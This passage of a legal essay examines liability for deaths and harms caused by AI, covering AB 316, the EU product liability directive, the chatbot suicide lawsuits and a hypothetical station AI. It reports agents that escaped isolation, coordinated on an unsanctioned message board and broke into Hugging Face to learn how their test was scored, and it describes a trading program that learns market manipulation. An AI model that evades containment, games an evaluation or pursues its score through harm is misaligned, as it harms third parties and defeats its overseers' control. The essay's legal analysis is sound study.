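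Hallevy's article is also a source for the account of the Japanese factory robot that supposedly identified a worker as a threat. Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam repeat it and call the death "cold blooded, premeditated murder". The Hustle's *When robots kill*, which draws on news archives and official records, instead supports the account that the robot malfunctioned. Opening the safety barrier around the robot should have cut its power, but the robot came back on. An investigation found that many Japanese factories tended to disregard regulations. If this account is right, a court should ask why the power came back on and whether the factory enforced its own safety rules, and it doesn't need to examine the robot's state of mind.

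### Risky agents without intentions

Civil courts, which decide who has to pay for a harm, often don't need to know what anyone was thinking. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes to extend this approach to AI. It argues that AI programs have no intentions, so if liability depended on intention, companies could escape it by using a program in place of a person. Under the principle it proposes, that substitution should not lower anyone's duty of care.

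They propose that where a rule depends on intention, courts should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. They also propose that courts judge the people behind the program by an objective standard, usually what a reasonable person would have done, whatever those people actually knew or wanted. Those people could be liable when an AI acts on their behalf, when they design, train or supervise it carelessly, or when they host it for others to use despite a foreseeable danger.

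If a court applied the presumption to the station, it would treat the AI in version 2 as having intended the deaths, much as Sidgwick's definition does. It would no longer distinguish between needing the crew dead and not caring whether they die. That distinction matters for understanding the machine, but a court that only has to decide who pays the families doesn't need it. In version 3, the court would ask whether a reasonable developer or operator would have made sure the AI's model included the crew.

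Ayres and Balkin favor judging design by the test that American courts use for defective products, which compares the risk of a design with the cost of making it safer. For example, the missing lock would have cut the chance of a fatal event by 0.01, and a fatal event kills two people, so the lock would have prevented an average of 0.02 deaths per station. If a court valued a life at $10 million, the developer should have fitted the lock at any cost below $200,000 per station. The same 1% that seems too small for a manslaughter charge could easily be enough for a civil claim.

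The proposal is less convincing for crimes. Ayres and Balkin would apply a standard of reasonableness even where the law requires a human actor to have been reckless or to have acted knowingly or purposely. They argue that those requirements exist mainly to protect human liberty, and that a program has no liberty to protect. But a human would serve the prison sentence, and an engineer who made an honest mistake should not get a murderer's sentence because the mistake was in a machine. Ayres and Balkin work out their idea for defamation and copyright, where usually only money is at stake, and it should probably be limited to those areas.

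Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more selective about when to treat a machine's conduct as intentional. They propose factors for deciding this for a particular legal purpose, and apply their approach to wrongful-death claims against a chatbot company. They argue that attributing an AI's conduct to the people behind it achieves what supporters of legal personhood for AI want, without calling the AI a person.

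### Deterring a machine without blaming it

Nerantzi and Sartor discuss cases where neither the machine nor any human deserves punishment. In what they call a hard AI crime, an AI intentionally does something that would be a crime for a human, and the people behind it neither intended this nor could reasonably have foreseen it. Their example is a trading program whose goal is to make money. It learns to place large orders and cancel them before anyone can accept, which misleads other traders and moves the price. The program does this because it is the most profitable method it has found, not in order to harm the market.

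To convict someone in a case like this, courts would have to give up the principle that only people at fault deserve conviction. If they convict nobody, nothing discourages the next program. Nerantzi and Sartor propose asking how to prevent the crime instead of who is to blame. They borrow from the economist Gary Becker, who in the 1960s described criminals as people who weigh the expected gain from a crime against the penalty and the chance of getting caught. This describes most human offenders poorly, and many people object to punishing someone purely to influence others, but neither objection applies to a machine that maximizes a score and has no moral rights.

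Civil damages make a wrongdoer pay for the harm, but someone who gains more than they pay can do it again. Nerantzi and Sartor therefore want a penalty large enough to cancel the gain. If a court valued each life at the station at 50 points and took only that many points from the AI for each death, the crew would be no safer, because the AI in version 2 waits only if it loses more than 83.3 points per death.

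This scheme has a gap, however, because Nerantzi and Sartor focus on harm that an AI chooses as a means to its goal. Their theory could cover version 1 but not version 2, where the deaths are a side effect. They require intention partly to avoid discouraging useful activities that occasionally go wrong. That concern is reasonable, because an AI that lost points for every death might refuse to assist with risky surgery. But a penalty would work as well on the AI in version 2 as on the one in version 1, and the crew need just as much protection from it.

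A penalty is also harder to apply to a language model, which doesn't usually use an explicit score to choose its actions. Developers would have to train it to avoid the harm, with less certain results. Either way, someone has to build in the deterrent. *AI Crime*, a research project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, concludes that the only candidates for punishment are people who fail to build such a mechanism into their AI agents or who delegate to them carelessly. Either failure would be easier for a prosecutor to prove than what a developer foresaw. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* considers a related option, creating new offenses of endangerment. Such an offense could apply to the developer of the thousand stations before anyone had died.

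### The law of dogs

A group at Harvard has looked to the law on dogs for a way to classify AI agents. Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, explains the framework he developed with Jonathan Zittrain and Josh Joseph in *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (Harvard Gazette, 2026). The framework sorts agents by how dangerous they are and whether someone controls them and can answer for them. The examples in the table are Weinstock's.

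| | Less dangerous | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Has an owner | Pomeranian: an airline's chatbot offers a discount that the airline doesn't want to honor | Pit bull: a military AI system |
| Has no owner | Fox: an agent spreads false rumors about a programmer who rejected its code | Wolf: an agent empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

The station's AI is like a pit bull in that it is dangerous but has a known owner whom the families can sue. As with King Alfred's goring ox, a court can judge the owner alone, but the owner's state of mind may still matter. Traditionally, English and American courts held the keeper of a wild animal liable whatever precautions he had taken, but held a dog's owner liable only if he knew the dog was vicious. Many US states have since dropped that requirement for dog bites. A legislature that applied the law of dogs to AI would have to decide whether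 owners are liable for harm an AI causes before they know it is dangerous.

Weinstock is most worried about the wolves, agents he expects to take orders from other agents through so many layers that nobody can trace the harm back to a person. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes some of his proposals. Agents could carry digital "dog tags" that identify their owners and permissions, and the industry could fund compensation for victims when no owner can be found. For agents that nobody can trace to a person, Weinstock suggests a legal status like a corporation's.

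Dog tags and compensation funds seem useful even if one rejects the analogy. Giving agents corporate status is riskier, because a developer might prefer its most dangerous agents to have no owner. Someone who builds an agent and loses track of it has still made a choice, and the law should not reward them for it.

### Whether a gap needs a new law

In its paper, the Law Commission accepts that there may be cases in which no person or company is liable for harm that an AI has caused. The paper does not propose any reforms, according to PPC Land. The Commission mentions legal personality for AI as a "perhaps radical option" and warns that this could shield developers from liability.

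This caution makes sense, because a gap in liability is not always a fault in the law. When a careful lorry driver runs over a child, nobody is guilty of a crime, and few people would want to invent one. The case for a new law is stronger if the gap lets careless people escape liability or leaves the victim's family with nothing. The Law Commission also points out that if nobody knows who is liable, companies may struggle to get insurance, and victims may then go without help. Its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) includes a project on product liability and emerging technologies. That is probably the right place to start, since a family can get compensation through product liability without any finding about a guilty mind.

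### The rules in December 2026

Under a California law, AB 316, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the office of Maggy Krell, the assemblywoman behind the bill, mentioned cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

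AB 316 still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and how far anyone else was at fault. The station's developer couldn't defend itself by saying that the AI decided on its own to cut the heating, but it could argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen this, or that the operator installed the AI in an occupied building against instructions. The argument about foreseeability is close to the one the law prohibits. In its analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that systems which learn can behave in ways their developers could not foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply foreseeability to them. AB 316 doesn't resolve that problem. It also applies only to civil claims and doesn't create a new kind of claim, so the families would still have to show that the developer was negligent or that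 the product was defective.

The European Union has gone further for products. Under Directive 2024/2853, someone who suffers harm has to prove that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and damage includes death and medically recognized psychological harm. It applies to products that go on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

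A family with no access to an AI system can find it very hard to prove that the system was defective. Courts can therefore order a company to disclose evidence, and presume that the product was defective if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after its release. A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defense. This is harder than showing that the harm was unforeseeable, because the test is what anyone could have known, not what a reasonable company would have expected.

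The directive covers manufacturers and some others in the supply chain, but not an operator who merely uses the product carelessly. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have helped victims get evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. A family suing the station's operator in Europe would therefore have to rely on the fault rules of whichever country's law applied.

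### The suits over chatbots and the Florida investigation

American courts are already dealing with deaths that families blame on AI systems. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to one of the company's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle her case and several others, so no jury would decide whether the companies were liable.

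Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. In October they added a claim that, in the year before he died, OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards on conversations about suicide. In November OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death, and argued that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. AB 316 would not rule out a defense like this, because the defense concerns causation and the user's conduct rather than the chatbot's autonomy.

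In neither case do the parents have to prove that the chatbot wanted their child to die, or that anyone at the company did. What they have to show about a human mind depends on the claim, and criminal charges would require more:

| Claim or charge | What it requires about a human mind |
|---|---|
| Defective product, under strict liability | Nothing |
| Negligence | What a reasonable company would have known and done |
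| Punitive damages in California, based on disregard for safety | Someone in senior management consciously disregarded people's safety |
| Manslaughter by culpable negligence in Florida | Reckless disregard of human life |
| Helping to commit murder in Florida | An intention that the murder take place |

If the Raines could prove the claim that OpenAI deliberately weakened its safeguards, and also show that managers knew of the danger, they might get punitive damages. California's Civil Code calls this kind of conscious disregard "malice", even if no one wished to hurt anybody. The Pennsylvania court used the word in the same old legal sense for the boy who played Russian poker.

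Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI concerns an April 2025 shooting that killed two people at Florida State University. The accused gunman had used ChatGPT. A person appears to have intended these deaths, unlike those at the station, so the question is whether OpenAI shares the guilt.

A company can be a defendant, but its guilty mind normally has to come from the people who work for it. Suppose ChatGPT gave the gunman information that helped him. To convict OpenAI of helping to commit murder, prosecutors would have to show that someone there intended the killings, and it is hard to imagine evidence of that. A manslaughter conviction is more plausible, but still difficult. Prosecutors would have to show that the system was likely to help someone kill, that people at the company knew this or it should have been obvious to them, and that they released it or left it running with reckless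 disregard for human life. Knowing that some users are violent would probably not be enough, since companies that sell cars or maps know that too. Internal warnings about similar conversations would be much stronger evidence.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody died, but this is probably the closest real case to a machine causing harm in pursuit of knowledge. Harvard Magazine describes the agents as aiming to cheat on a security test. An August 2026 investigation by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded, however, that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than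 to steal the answers.

On METR's account, the agents had nothing against Hugging Face. Its security stood between them and something they were trying to find out, so the break-in resembles the obstacle version of the station, though with far less at stake. OpenAI built the agents and was running the test, so they were more like a pit bull that had slipped its leash. Harvard Magazine therefore seems wrong to present the episode as a version of the wolf scenario, in which dangerous agents have no owner.

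California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot", acknowledging that the danger is serious but not conceding that it should have foreseen the attack.

To prove that allegation, California would need evidence of what a reasonable company would have anticipated when it gave many capable agents a hacking test and relied on those safeguards to contain them. It would not have to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted or expected the attack. Earlier attempts by agents to get around restrictions would be relevant, as would any warnings from staff. The agents' motive matters less, though an attack is easier to foresee if it helps with the task the company set.

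AB 316 may not prevent OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted on their own. The law covers AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", but here the plaintiff is the state and the direct victim was Hugging Face, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the law doesn't apply. Even if it does, they could still dispute whether the attack was foreseeable.

If the attack had shut down a hospital's computers and a patient had died, a prosecutor would have faced a harder task than California does now. Foreseeing that agents might break into another company's systems does not mean foreseeing that someone might die as a result. The prosecutor would have needed to find people who knew of a risk to life, or whose failure to notice it was grossly negligent. The next such case may be easier to prove, because a developer who runs a similar test with weak containment can no longer say that it had no idea what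 its agents might do. A prosecutor could therefore try to prove recklessness rather than negligence.
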